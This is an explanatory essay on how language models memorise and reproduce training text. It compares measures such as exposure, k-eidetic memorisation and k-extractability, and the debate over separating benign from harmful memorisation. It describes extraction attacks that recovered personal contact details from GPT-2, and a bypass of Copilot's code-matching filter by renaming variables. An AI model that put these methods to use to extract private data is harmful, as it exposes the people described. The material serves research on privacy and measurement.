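# Benign and harmful memorisation in language models: whether to separate them, and how to define the harmful kind

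## How models reproduce training text, and how it was first measured (2019–2022)

A language model is a program that assigns probabilities to text. Large language models learn those probabilities from very large collections of writing, most of it gathered from the web. Memorisation means that a model has encoded a particular passage of that writing in its weights, the numbers that training adjusts. The usual sign of it is that the model can reproduce the passage word for word. The passages that models reproduce include people's email addresses and pages from books still in copyright, but also software licences and runs of numbers that any competent model could continue. The measure that most researchers adopted after 2022 counts all of these alike, and critics have disputed it ever since. The dispute depends on some details of how models produce text.

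### Tokens, probabilities and copies

A model handles text as a sequence of tokens, which are words, pieces of words or punctuation marks from a fixed vocabulary of perhaps 50,000 to 130,000 entries. Given the tokens so far, the model assigns every entry a probability of coming next. The probability of a longer continuation is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each computed given all the tokens before it.

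To generate text, the program picks a token, appends it to the input and repeats the step. Under greedy decoding it always picks the most probable token, so the same prompt always gives the same output. Under sampling it draws a token at random in proportion to the probabilities, sometimes from only the few most probable. This choice affects how often memorised text appears in the output. If the model gives each token in a fifty-token passage a probability of 0.9, greedy decoding reproduces the passage on every attempt, while sampling does so about once in 200 attempts, because 0.9^50 is about 0.005.

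Perplexity is a single figure for how well a model predicts a given passage of n tokens:

perplexity = exp( −(1/n) × Σ log p(token | tokens before it) )

A perplexity of 1 means that the model gave each token a probability of 1. A perplexity of 4 means that it did about as well as guessing among four equally likely tokens at every step.

Copying follows from the way developers train these models. Training adjusts the weights to make the tokens of the training text more probable. In *Extracting Training Data from Large Language Models*, Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues (2020) pointed out that the ideal solution to that task would be to memorise which token follows every opening in the training set. No model has the capacity to do that. Most passages affect the weights only slightly, and what the model retains from them is general, such as spelling, grammar and common facts. But some passages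 recur so often, or are worded so unusually, that the model ranks the true next token first at every step, and greedy decoding then reproduces the passage to its end.

Recurrence is the better understood of these causes. A duplicate is a passage that occurs more than once in the training data, exactly or with small differences. Lee, Ippolito and colleagues (2021), in *Deduplicating Training Data Makes Language Models Better*, found one 61-word English sentence more than 60,000 times in C4, a widely used collection of web text. When models trained on such data wrote without a prompt, over 1% of their output was copied verbatim from the training text. Removing the duplicates before training made models emit memorised text ten times less often.

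A model may have stored text that nobody can get it to produce. Hartmann, Suri and colleagues (2023), in *SoK*, an overview of the field, noted that defining memorisation by storage alone would require researchers to work out everything a model has learned, which nobody can do. Researchers therefore study extraction, which means prompting a model to produce stored text, and accept that they will miss some of it. The first three definitions of memorisation are different ways of making this compromise.

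### Exposure: planting a secret and ranking it

*The Secret Sharer* (Carlini, Liu and colleagues, 2018), which appeared at a security conference in 2019, offered developers a test for models trained on private text such as email. The developer plants a secret in the training text and measures how much the trained model reveals about it. The planted string is called a canary, after the bird in the coal mine.

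The tester first fixes a template, for example "The random number is" followed by nine digits, then draws the digits at random, adds the sentence to the training data and trains the model as usual. Afterwards the tester computes how probable the model makes the planted sentence, does the same for every other sentence that the template allows (a billion of them, in this case), and sorts them from most to least probable. The canary's place in that list is its rank, and

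exposure = log₂ |R| − log₂ rank

where |R| is the number of ways to fill the template. With nine digits the maximum is about 30, which a canary reaches when it ranks first. A canary in the middle of the list scores 1, the result to expect from a model that has learned nothing about it. Each further point halves the number of guesses that a person with access to the model would need. Going through a billion candidates is slow, so in practice the researchers estimated the rank from a sample.

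In the paper's demonstration, the planted number, 281265017, ranked first. The paper scored sentences by log-perplexity, the number of bits it takes to encode a sentence under the model, so a more probable sentence takes fewer bits. The canary took 14.63 bits and the runner-up, which differed in one digit, took 18.56, so the model made the planted number about fifteen times as probable as the runner-up. Greedy decoding would still have missed it, because the most likely digit after "The random number is" was 0 and the planted number begins with 2. Exposure can therefore detect a string that the model has stored but would not produce unaided.

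The comparison with unplanted alternatives is needed because a raw probability is hard to interpret. Any decent model of English will assign a higher probability to "Mary had a little lamb" than to "correct horse battery staple", even if only the second phrase was in its training data. Random digits avoid this problem because nothing else in the data helps to predict them. They also suit what the researchers set out to measure, which they called *unintended* memorisation, the retention of data that are irrelevant to the task and do not improve the model's accuracy. The researchers called such data secrets, and remarked that if they had planted phrases useful for the task, memorising those might even be desirable.

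Their experiments showed how easily the unintended kind arises. They added one sentence containing a social security number to five megabytes of financial news and trained a small model of about 600,000 parameters (weights) on it. Given the opening of the sentence and the first few digits, the model completed the number. This was not a result of training for too long, the usual explanation at the time. In one run, exposure reached 3 after one pass over the data and 8 after three. In another, which the researchers deliberately continued past the useful point, exposure peaked when the model performed best on unseen text. To check that planted strings were not a special case, they trained models on the emails of employees of Enron, the bankrupt energy company, and recovered three of ten credit card and social security numbers already present in them. Larger scale reduced memorisation in Smart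 Compose, Google's commercial tool for completing sentences in email, whose model had trained on billions of word sequences. A canary inserted 10,000 times reached an exposure of only 10, far too low for anyone to extract it.

Researchers still use the method. *Unmasking the Secret Code* (2026) applies the same formula to codes planted during fine-tuning (further training of a finished model on a smaller set of data), because comparing likelihoods can detect slight effects that don't show in the generated text. In *Hubble*, Wei, Godbole and colleagues (2025) planted book passages, biographies and exam questions up to 256 times in the training data of models with up to 8 billion parameters. Exposure is limited because it needs a template and a list of equally plausible fillings, which is easy to write for a telephone number but impossible for a paragraph of a novel.

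### k-eidetic memorisation: rare text from a real model

Experiments with planted secrets did not show whether large models also reproduce ordinary training text. Carlini and colleagues argued that a model can memorise some of its training text even if it hardly overfits, because its average loss can hide a few passages that it predicts abnormally well. Many people had thought large models would not reproduce training text, because memorisation was supposed to go with overfitting, where a model does much better on its training data than on new text, and large models hardly overfit. Carlini and colleagues tested GPT-2, which OpenAI had trained on 40 gigabytes of web pages and whose training loss was only about 10% below its loss on unseen text.

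They needed a definition that did not depend on planting strings in the training data. A string is *extractable*, in their sense, if it is the model's most likely continuation of some prompt. It is *k-eidetic memorised* if it is extractable and appears in at most k documents of the training data. ("Eidetic" is the technical word for photographic memory.) Because k counts documents rather than occurrences, it was 1 for a random 87-character string that they extracted, which occurred ten times in the training data but only on one page.

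For the attack itself they generated 600,000 samples from GPT-2 and looked for those likely to be copies. Simply taking the samples with the lowest perplexity worked badly, since this brought up the numbers from 1 to 100, or one phrase repeated over and over. So they compared GPT-2's perplexity with a second yardstick, such as a smaller version of GPT-2 or the file-compression program zlib, and kept samples that GPT-2 predicted unexpectedly well by comparison. A compressor also does well on repetitive text, and such text dropped down the list. They then selected 1,800 candidates and searched for them on the web by hand, and OpenAI checked the candidates against the training data. In all, 604 were genuine. Carlini and colleagues sorted these by content, and some fall under more than one heading:

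| Content of the extracted passage | Number |
|---|---|
| US and international news | 109 |
| Log files and error reports | 79 |
| Licences, terms of use, copyright notices | 54 |
| Lists of named items (games, countries) | 54 |
| Forum or wiki entries | 53 |
| Working web addresses | 50 |
| Named individuals outside the news | 46 |
| Promotional text | 45 |
| Random-looking strings (identifiers, encoded data) | 35 |
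| Contact information | 32 |
| Computer code | 31 |
| Configuration files | 30 |
| Religious texts | 25 |
| Pseudonyms | 15 |
| Donald Trump's tweets and quotations | 12 |
| Web forms | 11 |
| Technology news | 11 |
| Lists of numbers | 10 |

Half of the 32 passages with contact information gave the details of private individuals, and half those of businesses. In one case GPT-2 produced a person's full name, postal address, email address, telephone number and fax number. It also reproduced the full MIT licence, a short standard text that permits free use of software, and in nearly ten cases it counted upwards from some whole number.

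The researchers considered some of these results more serious than others, and used k to distinguish them. The licence was memorised only for a very large k, since it occurs thousands of times, whereas a private person's telephone number appears in a handful of documents at most. They wrote that no particular value of k marked the point where harm began, but that memorisation with a small k was more likely to be unintended and potentially harmful. They knew that rarity was an imperfect proxy for privacy. The name of an unreleased product would still be secret even if a company's staff mentioned it in hundreds of internal messages. Conversely, the contact details in their main example were not secret, because their owner had published them for users of a software project. The problem was that the model could reproduce them in any other setting.

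The definition is still in use. *On the Effectiveness of Membership Inference in Targeted Data Extraction* (2025) adopts it for a benchmark of sequences that occur only once in the training data, and treats low k as the more worrying case. Carlini and colleagues themselves noticed that if any prompt is allowed, "Repeat the following sentence" makes every sentence extractable. They avoided this by using only short prompts. Both this limit and the filter against number runs and repetitions were part of their search procedure, not the definition.

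### k-extractability: the measure that became standard

A search of this kind shows that models copy training text, but gives little indication of how much. The 604 passages were a tiny fraction of GPT-2's training data. In *Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models*, Carlini, Lee and colleagues (2022) wanted to measure the proportion of training text that models reproduce. They worked with models whose training data were public, so, unlike an attacker, they could take passages directly from the data and prompt the model with the beginnings.

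Their definition splits a training passage into a prefix and the suffix that follows it. The suffix is *extractable with k tokens of context* if the model, given a prefix of k tokens, generates the suffix exactly under greedy decoding. (Here k counts tokens of prompt, whereas in k-eidetic memorisation it counted documents.) If the data contain "My phone number is 555-6789" and the model completes "My phone number is" with those digits, the number is extractable with four words of context.

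To apply the test to a slightly longer example, suppose the training data contain the sentence "Deliveries for the bakery go to the blue door behind the chapel", each word is one token, and k is 5. The model receives "Deliveries for the bakery go". The probabilities below are invented.

| Step | Model's most probable token | Its probability | Token in the training data | Match |
|---|---|---|---|---|
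| 1 | to | 0.81 | to | yes |
| 2 | the | 0.74 | the | yes |
| 3 | blue | 0.46 | blue | yes |
| 4 | door | 0.88 | door | yes |
| 5 | behind | 0.52 | behind | yes |
| 6 | the | 0.90 | the | yes |
| 7 | chapel | 0.39 | chapel | yes |

All seven tokens match, so the suffix is extractable with five tokens of context. The product of the probabilities is about 0.044, so sampling would produce the same seven words only about once in 23 attempts. If "back" had been slightly more probable than "blue" at step 3, greedy decoding would have chosen "back", and the passage would have failed the test even if the model had then continued correctly with "door behind the chapel". Biderman, Prashanth and colleagues, in *Emergent and Predictable Memorization in Large Language Models*, give partial credit in such cases, here six sevenths, but they too call a sequence memorised only when every token is correct.

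The example also shows that a pass doesn't establish which tokens the model memorised and which it guessed. A model could predict "to" and "the" from grammar alone, and one that had never seen this sentence might well guess "door" after "blue". Only "blue" and "chapel" seem to reflect knowledge of this particular sentence, but the test weights every token equally.

Seven tokens would be far too few in practice, so Carlini and colleagues used suffixes of fifty tokens, about 25 words on average in their data. They tested the GPT-Neo models, whose training data is public. Running every training passage through the largest model would have taken more than thirty years on a single graphics processor, so they drew samples of about 50,000 sequences. One sample was uniform, and another deliberately included many heavily duplicated passages, which a uniform sample would hardly ever catch.

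In that second sample, they found that the share of extractable text rose log-linearly with model size, the number of copies in the training data and the length of the prompt. Multiplying any of these by a fixed factor added a roughly fixed amount to the share. A tenfold increase in model size added 19 percentage points. Passages with only a few copies were seldom extractable, though some were. The largest model, with 6 billion parameters, completed 33% of the sequences when given 50 tokens of context and 65% when given 450. The researchers called the effect of prompt length the discoverability phenomenon, because some stored text can be found only with a long and exact prompt.

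The percentages are high because the sample contained many duplicated passages. The researchers concluded from the uniform sample that at least 1% of the training data was extractable from the largest model. The trend for duplicates was less regular in T5, a family of models that learn to fill gaps in a text. T5 models memorised passages with about 140 copies more often than passages with 160 to 200. Most of the passages with about 140 copies consisted mainly of blank space, which is easy to predict however often it occurs.

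Later work has mostly refined these findings. Wei and colleagues showed that memorisation depends on the number of copies relative to the size of the whole training set, so a password seen once in a small collection is better memorised than one seen once in a large collection. *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models* (2025) confirms that longer prefixes expose more memorised text, and adds that no prefix, however long, can extract arbitrary text. The 2022 paper underestimated the effect of the decoding method. It reported little difference between greedy decoding and one alternative, and did not test random sampling. According to a survey by Xiong, Zhao and colleagues, *The Landscape of Memorization in LLMs* (2025), later studies found that sampling consistently reveals memorised text that greedy decoding misses.

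The test caught on because it needs only one model, its training data and a few hours of computing. Exposure, by contrast, works only for specially made strings, and counterfactual memorisation, which compares models trained with and without a passage, would have required hundreds or thousands of training runs. *Undesirable Memorization in Large Language Models* (Satvaty, Verberne and Turkmen, 2024), a survey since extended to work up to December 2025, reports that string matching is the dominant method and that a fifty-token prefix and fifty-token suffix are the norm. *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search* (2026) also describes this set-up as common.

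As Biderman and colleagues restate it, the definition requires only that the string is in the training data and that the model generates it from the k tokens before it. It no longer requires the memorisation to be unintended or the text to be rare. Carlini and colleagues still open the 2022 paper by calling memorisation undesirable, and the first reason they give is that it exposes users' data, but harm is not part of the definition. Because good guessing could pass for memory, they also ran GPT-2 on the same prompts as a check. Their examples show what kinds of text meet the definition. The passages that every model size completed were mostly odd bits of code or much-copied texts such as open-source licences. Many of the passages that the largest model completed despite their occurring only two or three times in the training data were simple sequences, such as a list of file names that differed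 by one digit.

### Four test strings and two questions

Four strings make the differences between definitions easier to see. Suppose that all of them are in a model's training data:

- the whole numbers from 7,301 to 7,350 in order, a run that occurs on one web page only;
- the MIT licence, which occurs thousands of times;
- a private person's telephone number, which occurs once;
- the chorus of a popular song still in copyright, which occurs on hundreds of lyrics pages.

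| Test string | Exposure | k-eidetic memorisation | k-extractability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Numbers counting upwards | Not applicable: no random part | Memorised with k = 1, the most serious grade | Extractable |
| Open-source licence | Not applicable | Memorised only for very large k | Extractable |
| Telephone number seen once | Applicable: rank it among all numbers of that format | Memorised with k = 1, if any prompt brings it out | Seldom extractable |
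| Chorus of a popular song | Not applicable | Memorised only for large k | Probably extractable |

Exposure works well for the telephone number but doesn't help with the other examples. The k-eidetic definition treats rarity as the warning sign, which leads to errors in both directions. It puts the counting numbers in the same class as the telephone number, and it misses the song, whose owner may object to copying however many copies already exist. Under k-extractability, the licence, the numbers and the chorus all count equally. The telephone number usually won't count, since Carlini and colleagues found that text seen once is rarely memorised, and if the model does produce it, it counts the same as any other passage.

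These verdicts conflate two questions. One is the factual question of whether the model stored the passage or could have produced the same words without ever having seen them. The counting numbers are predictable text, so a match on them is at best weak evidence of storage. When a test counts such cases as memorised, researchers now call them spurious memorisation. No one could guess the exact wording of the licence, so a model that reproduces it has almost certainly stored it.

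Whether memorisation is harmful depends on how it affects people. Reciting the licence injures nobody, so memorising it is benign. Reciting the telephone number may expose someone, and reciting the chorus may infringe somebody's rights, so memorisation of that sort is harmful. Biderman and colleagues wrote in 2023 that "only some memorization is bad", and added that a model ought to memorise facts. Satvaty and colleagues treat desirability as separate from how easily text can be extracted, and observe that what is desirable may differ between a user, a copyright holder and the person the text describes. Counting matching tokens cannot settle what is desirable for each of them. Any definition of harmful memorisation therefore needs to address both whether a passage was stored and whether reproducing it harms anyone.

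## The objection that the standard definition is too broad (2022–2023)

The extractability test counts both a run of numbers and a private telephone number as memorised. In 2023 EleutherAI, which relied on the test itself, objected to this in *Semantic Memorization*, an open research project. Carlini and colleagues had established the test using EleutherAI's GPT-Neo models and The Pile, the public collection of text that EleutherAI had compiled and trained them on.

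### The argument

EleutherAI thought that the standard definition captured the spirit of the problem but was "too broad". Its reasoning has four premises and a conclusion:

1. People worry about memorisation mainly because a model might reveal sensitive text, such as personal information or trade secrets.
2. The extractability test counts every training passage that a model completes exactly, including highly repetitive text, computer code and passages with only one true continuation.
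3. Researchers treat whatever the test counts as undesirable.
4. Much of the repetitive text, code and single-continuation text is benign.
5. Therefore the number of extractable passages does not measure what people fear.

EleutherAI called it a conjecture that the definition takes in too many benign passages, and gave no estimate of how many there are.

The claim that researchers treat every match as undesirable is only partly fair. Carlini and colleagues do call memorisation undesirable, because it exposes users' data, because easily memorised text is often of low quality, which makes the model less useful, and because it is unfair for a model to memorise some texts more than others. If they are right about quality, memorising thousands of cookie notices makes a model worse even though the notices harm nobody. Biderman and colleagues used the same test in April 2023 without assuming that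 every match is bad. They imagined an engineer who knows which small part of the training data the model must not memorise and wants to know whether it will.

The conclusion also depends on the harmful share of reproduced passages varying between models. If the share were constant, the total would still rank models correctly. In a hypothetical example, one model reproduces 1,000 training passages, five of which contain private telephone numbers, and another reproduces 600, forty of which do. A developer who chose the model with the lower total would release the second, which exposes eight times as many people. The project had no data on whether real models differ in this way.

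### GPT-2 and The Pile

EleutherAI's main evidence came from a check that Carlini and colleagues had run on their own results. They had given the same prompts to GPT-2 models of similar sizes to see whether larger models were simply better at guessing. OpenAI had trained GPT-2 on WebText, a different collection of web pages, so if GPT-2 could complete a passage from The Pile, a model should be able to do so without having seen it.

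They made the comparison both on the sample with many duplicated passages and on a uniform sample of 100,000 sequences. The uniform figures here are for the longest sequences, where the model was given 950 tokens and had to produce the next 50.

| Sample | Models trained on The Pile | GPT-2 |
|---|---|---|
| Many heavily duplicated passages | 40% (1.3 billion parameters) | about 6% (similar size) |
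| Uniform | 4% (125 million parameters); 7% (6 billion) | 2% (1.5 billion parameters) |

In the sample with many duplicates, GPT-2's share of exact fifty-token matches hardly grew with model size, whereas the GPT-Neo models' share rose. Carlini and colleagues concluded that the larger GPT-Neo models really had memorised more. *The Pile* (Gao, Biderman and colleagues, 2021) supports this conclusion by showing that larger versions of GPT-2 and GPT-3 predict the Pile dataset better on average than smaller ones, although OpenAI trained neither on it. So models can get better at predicting this kind of text without producing many more exact matches.

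If GPT-2 is a fair stand-in for a model that has never seen the text, these figures also put an upper limit on the share of matches that are spurious. Where duplicates were common, GPT-2 completed 6% of the passages and the GPT-Neo model 40%, so GPT-2 could also complete at most 15% of the passages that the GPT-Neo model matched. In the uniform sample, the limit is 29% for the largest model and 50% for the smallest. The objection therefore has more force for ordinary text, where few passages have enough copies for a model to memorise them and guessable ones can make up more of the matches. Carlini and colleagues allowed for this in their headline estimate, that 1% of The Pile is extractable from the largest model, by excluding whatever GPT-2 could also complete.

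But GPT-2 may have seen some of the passages. EleutherAI conceded this, writing that either the two training sets overlapped or most competent models could predict such passages unseen. Carlini and colleagues printed six passages that GPT-2 completed, with their own view of the cause:

| Passage from The Pile that GPT-2 completed | Explanation |
|---|---|
| A list of rising prices, from $165 to $380 | Follows a sequence |
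| Computer code that defines a series of numbered settings | Follows a sequence |
| Part of President Eisenhower's speech on the "military-industrial complex" | In both training sets |
| Links and notices from the *Guardian*'s data pages | In both training sets |
| A cannabis news service's description of itself | In both training sets |
| A website's disclaimer and terms for reposting its articles | In both training sets |

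No model could predict the next fifty tokens of Eisenhower's speech just from knowing English. But the researchers chose examples they found interesting, so four out of six is not an estimate of the overlap. Elsewhere they describe GPT-2's completions as mostly number sequences, repeated tokens and common phrases.

The same text could have entered both collections through links on Reddit. About 10% of The Pile by weight is OpenWebText2, and Gao and colleagues explain that its compilers selected web pages the way OpenAI had for WebText, by how many upvotes links to them received on Reddit. A page that was popular there before OpenAI collected its data could easily be in both. Overlap is even more likely for heavily duplicated passages, since text with hundreds of copies in one large sample of the web will probably have some in another.

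The comparison can also err in the other direction. Gao and colleagues found that GPT-2 performed poorly on many parts of The Pile, such as academic writing. A model that had learned the conventions of such text might complete some passages that GPT-2 could not, without having seen those passages. GPT-2's 6% therefore probably includes some text that it had stored and leaves out some that a better-suited model could have guessed. The experiment cannot show which error is larger.

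Later researchers found cleaner comparisons. Huang, Yang and Potts (2024), in *Demystifying Verbatim Memorization in Large Language Models*, studied a 6.9-billion-parameter model from EleutherAI's Pythia family, for which earlier saved copies exist from many points in training. Of the sequences that this model had apparently memorised, 94% occurred at least once in every five million training examples. The other 6% were rarer, and the researchers went through them by hand:

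| Type of rare sequence | Share |
|---|---|
| Template whose variable part is usually in the prompt | 54% |
| Variant of another text, with different spacing, punctuation or wording | 21% |
| Number sequence or repetition | 17% |
| Combination of frequent patterns | 8% |

In some cases, the model could already produce the sequence at a checkpoint saved before it had trained on it, which is direct evidence that the match was spurious. In others, the sequence was more common than it seemed because exact matching had missed slightly different copies. This supports EleutherAI's premise that the test counts text a model can produce without memorising it, but only for a small part of the text the test finds.

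The share of matches that are spurious also depends on the length of the suffix. *Extractable Memorization From First Principles* (Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues, 2026) treats baselines such as the GPT-2 comparison as informal sanity checks. Using matched controls on Wikipedia text, it estimates that the spurious share is about 24% for ten-token suffixes and near zero for fifty-token suffixes. The share may well be higher in a mixed collection such as The Pile, because computer code contains more templates than encyclopedia prose, but spurious matches are probably still a minority at the usual fifty tokens.

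### Two meanings of "benign"

GPT-2 had probably stored four of the six passages it completed, so those four are poor evidence that models can predict training text without having seen it. Yet all six look benign, because none exposes anyone's private details. EleutherAI was using "benign" both for spurious matches, like the list of prices, and for text that the model had stored but that harms nobody, like Eisenhower's speech.

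The project's phrase about passages with only one true continuation doesn't distinguish text a model can work out, such as a run of counting numbers, from text it has to have learned, such as the MIT licence. Code can be either kind, since a numbered list of settings follows a pattern, whereas the standard opening of a web page is a text that programmers copy.

A test that removed every spurious match would therefore still leave most of the harmless text in the count. A perfect control would be a model trained on all of The Pile except the passage being tested and its copies. It would still complete the price list, so the price list would drop out of the count. It would fail to complete the speech and the licence, so these would correctly stay in the count as memorised text. *Recite, Reconstruct, Recollect* (Prashanth, Deng and colleagues, 2024), the paper that came out of the project, sorts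 passages by how the model came to produce them. It reports that highly duplicated passages were the majority of what Pythia models memorised. In natural language, these were largely website boilerplate, religious texts and legal wording such as software licences.

Unlike the perfect control, a comparison with GPT-2 removes whatever both models have stored. This includes some licences and speeches, which the critics may have wanted removed. But GPT-2 had also memorised people's contact details, so if a page with someone's telephone number were in both training sets and both models could recite it, the comparison would remove the number too. Researchers can subtract what another model can produce to estimate how predictable text is, but this is an unsafe way to discard harmless text.

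*The Curious Case of Benign Memorization* (Anagnostidis, Bachmann and colleagues, 2022) uses "benign memorization" in a third sense, unrelated to these two. It found that image-recognition networks can memorise random labels and still learn useful features if they are also trained on altered versions of each image.

### Near copies that the test misses

Before EleutherAI objected that the definition was too broad, other researchers had argued that it was too narrow. In *Preventing Generation of Verbatim Memorization in Language Models Gives a False Sense of Privacy*, Ippolito, Tramèr and colleagues (2022) built a filter that stops a model from copying its training data exactly, then examined what it missed.

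Their filter, MemFree, checks each token the model proposes. If the token would complete a run of ten tokens that occurs in the training data, the filter sets its probability to zero and the model has to choose another. For example, if the model has written nine tokens of a licence and is about to add the tenth, "software", the filter rules out that token, and the model might write "program" instead or misspell the word.

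Checking every token against 800 gigabytes of text would be too slow, so the researchers used a Bloom filter, a compact record of which runs occur in the data. Lookups always find a recorded run but occasionally return a false match. To save space, the researchers recorded only runs that occurred at least ten times, because duplicated text is the most likely to be memorised. The filter took up 1.6 gigabytes, compared with 40.5 gigabytes for every run in The Pile.

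MemFree made the output of GPT-Neo models less like the training text, with the largest effect on heavily duplicated passages. But a reader would still call some of the output a copy. The models inserted spelling mistakes, changed the punctuation or spacing, or wrote "&" for "and", and then carried on with the memorised passage. Ippolito and colleagues found the same weakness in Copilot, GitHub's programming assistant, which had an option to block suggestions that matched public code. With that option on, Copilot did not complete a well-known function from the video game *Quake*. When the researchers translated the variable names in the prompt into French, it wrote out the function with French names.

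They then repeated the test of Carlini and colleagues with a looser criterion, counting a continuation as memorised if its BLEU score was above 0.75. BLEU is a measure from machine translation that scores two texts from 0 to 1 by how many short word sequences they share. In the most extreme case, this doubled the count. More recent work also finds that exact matching misses a lot of memorisation. *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search* (2026) reports that OLMo 2, an open model with 32 billion parameters, had a non-negligible chance of exactly reproducing each of 1.42% of the Wikipedia passages tested. Allowing small differences raised that share to 2.57%. For some passages in the study, the chance of an exact copy was zero but the chance of a near copy was over 85%.

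The complaint about near copies is serious, because someone whose address appears in the output is no less exposed if the model has changed a comma. It is also compatible with EleutherAI's complaint, since a test can both flag harmless passages and miss harmful ones. MemFree had both faults, blocking common ten-token phrases while letting through lightly altered copies of whole passages.

However, a looser criterion that accepts more near copies also accepts more text that a model has guessed almost correctly. Many of the outputs that stayed close to the original despite MemFree were lists of numbers. Ippolito and colleagues warned that their threshold of 0.75 could count too much as well as too little. They did not try to separate harmful memorisation from harmless memorisation, and gave a perfect quotation from a presidential speech as an example of the harmless kind.

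### The case for a broad measure

Exact matching survived both objections partly because it takes less computation than measuring near copies. A program can compare two strings of tokens almost instantly, whereas near copies are hard even to list, because a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens allows more than a trillion ways to change one or two tokens in a suffix of fifty. Checking whether a single output is a near copy is easy, but estimating by sampling how often a model will produce one can take about 100,000 attempts per passage. The 2026 study of near-verbatim extraction reduced this to the equivalent of about twenty attempts, but its method gives only a lower limit on the probability. Even for exact matching, Biderman and colleagues calculated that running all the training data through a model once takes about a third as much computation as training it, so they tested only the first 64 tokens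 of each 2,048-token sequence.

The broad measure also requires no judgement of harm. Two laboratories that test the same model on the same passages will get the same count, even if they disagree about whether memorising song lyrics or published telephone numbers is harmful. If they had to decide first which passages were harmful, their results might differ only because they disagreed about harm. Despite their criticism, Ippolito and colleagues still recommended exact matching as an efficient test for "obvious and undeniable memorization".

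Researchers can apply the broad test first and then look for harm among the passages it finds. The *Gemma 3 Technical Report* (2025), on a family of models from Google, takes this approach. Google's researchers gave the models fifty tokens from each of a large sample of training passages and compared the next fifty tokens the models produced with the original. They found about 24 times as many matches on average when they allowed differences of up to 10% as when they required exact matches. They then ran an automatic detector of personal information over the memorised output and found none, although the detector's rules were broad enough that they expected false alarms.

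That result supports part of EleutherAI's conjecture, since the number of passages these models memorised had almost no relation to how much personal information they revealed. It also shows that the broad definition need not be a problem if a separate check for harm follows it. But the check finds only what it is built to find, so a detector of personal information would miss a page copied from a novel.

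## Sorting memorised passages by how they were produced (2024–2025)

Google's researchers checked reproduced passages for harm, whereas Prashanth and colleagues sorted them by how a model probably came to produce them. Their taxonomy grew out of EleutherAI's project and takes its three categories from everyday talk about human memory. People recite a text they have seen many times, reconstruct one from a pattern they know, and sometimes recollect something they saw only once.

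### Recitation, reconstruction and recollection

Prashanth and colleagues started from a public list of the training passages that Pythia models complete exactly, with a prefix of 32 tokens and a suffix of 32. The models ranged from 70 million to 12 billion parameters, and EleutherAI had trained them on a deduplicated version of The Pile, in which many passages still had copies. The researchers applied these rules in order:

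1. If the suffix occurs at least six times in the training data, the passage counts as recitation.
2. If it occurs less often, but the passage follows a repeating or incrementing template, it counts as reconstruction.
3. Everything else counts as recollection.

| Category | Examples from the list, with the number of occurrences |
|---|---|
| Recitation | A Bible verse (175); part of a US court opinion (86); a publisher's postal address in New Zealand (2,303) |
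| Reconstruction | The numbers from 181 to 202 (2); a run of Turkish football seasons (1) |
| Recollection | Some verses from a gospel (4); a list of considerations in a child custody case (2); an encyclopedia entry on an Israeli settlement (2) |

To find templates, a program splits the text into items, converts numbers in other notations to decimal, and checks whether the items at regular intervals are identical or go up in equal steps. In "23: 0xf1, 24: 0xf2, 25: 0xf3", the first, third and fifth items are 23, 24 and 25, and the others are hexadecimal for 241, 242 and 243, so the passage counts as a template. The researchers acknowledged that a model could also use other patterns to reconstruct a passage.

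The cut-off of six copies was based on perplexity. Among passages with few copies, those a model has memorised tend to have much lower perplexity than those it hasn't. This difference was largest at six copies and almost disappeared for heavily duplicated text. Cut-offs of more than one and more than ten copies generally worked no better. Six is therefore a convenient cut-off, and there's no reason to think that the sixth exposure to a passage has a special effect.

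The recollected examples are surprising, because scripture and legal boilerplate are among the most copied texts there are. Prashanth and colleagues considered whether the same words were common in the data but tokenised differently. Their statistics were evidence against this. They conjectured that the model had memorised small differences between translations of the Bible, or between the numbering of legal texts. If so, most of the wording appeared many times in the data, and only the exact version was rare. Much of the recollected code also follows templates that the two rules miss. For example, one program defines a function called "mode_custom_5" and then an almost identical one called "mode_custom_6". Recollection is defined as whatever the two rules do not catch, and a good part of it seems to belong in the other two categories.

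### What changes with model size

Larger models memorised more of everything, but the categories grew at very different rates.

| Parameters | Recited | Reconstructed | Recollected | Recollected, as a share of all three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70 million | 362,550 | 30,430 | 18,468 | 4.5% |
| 1 billion | 878,456 | 49,253 | 105,163 | 10.2% |
| 6.9 billion | 1,416,014 | 53,968 | 210,314 | 12.5% |
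| 12 billion | 1,566,369 | 55,114 | 249,733 | 13.3% |

Prashanth and colleagues report that recollection rose from 4.49% to 11.34% of memorised passages, but the second figure should be 13.3% by their own counts. The error doesn't affect their main result, since recollection grew fastest either way, though it does undermine a smaller one. They describe a sudden increase in the share of reconstruction towards the end of the largest model's training, from 3.01% to 4.10%, and suggest that the model may have made a breakthrough with more complex templates. By their counts, the final share was 2.9%, so it didn't increase.

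From the smallest model to the largest, the number of recollected passages rose more than thirteenfold, while the number of reconstructed passages less than doubled. The smallest model could evidently continue a list of numbers almost as well as the largest. The growth in recollection matters more for privacy, because a private person's details are likely to appear on only a few pages.

The table also helps estimate how much of the standard count is spurious. Reconstruction is the only one of the three categories meant for text that a model could produce without having seen it, and it makes up between 3% and 7% of the matches. This is an underestimate because the rules miss some templates. But recitation accounts for over four fifths of the matches at every size, and a better template detector would not reclassify most of those.

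### Do the categories help to predict memorisation?

Prashanth and colleagues argued that sorting memorised passages into categories is useful if the causes of memorisation work differently in each one. They tested whether this held for their three categories by trying to predict which passages a model would memorise.

The researchers used logistic regression, which estimates the probability of an outcome from a weighted sum of features. The features included the number of copies, the model's perplexity, how common the tokens were and how far the text could be compressed. A generic version used one set of weights for all passages. The taxonomic version first sorted all passages, memorised or not, by the rules above and then fitted separate weights for each group. Three sets of weights might do better than one however the passages were grouped, so the researchers also built a third version,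 with three groups chosen by an automatic search. The search selected compressibility as the first feature for grouping and the number of copies as the second.

The taxonomic version was more accurate than both and gave more reliable probabilities, except on candidates for recollection. Its precision there was low, meaning that the model had not memorised many of the passages it was predicted to memorise. The automatic search was also limited to cut-offs at the 25th, 50th and 75th percentiles of each feature, so it may never have tested the researchers' own grouping.

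Additional copies made memorisation more likely for passages with fewer than six copies, but made little difference above that. An unpredictable prefix also made memorisation more likely, except for templates. The researchers' explanation is that an unusual opening often has only one continuation, so it works like an index entry for the passage, whereas a common opening can have many. Rare passages were less likely to be memorised if they contained rare tokens.

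### Guessed or recalled

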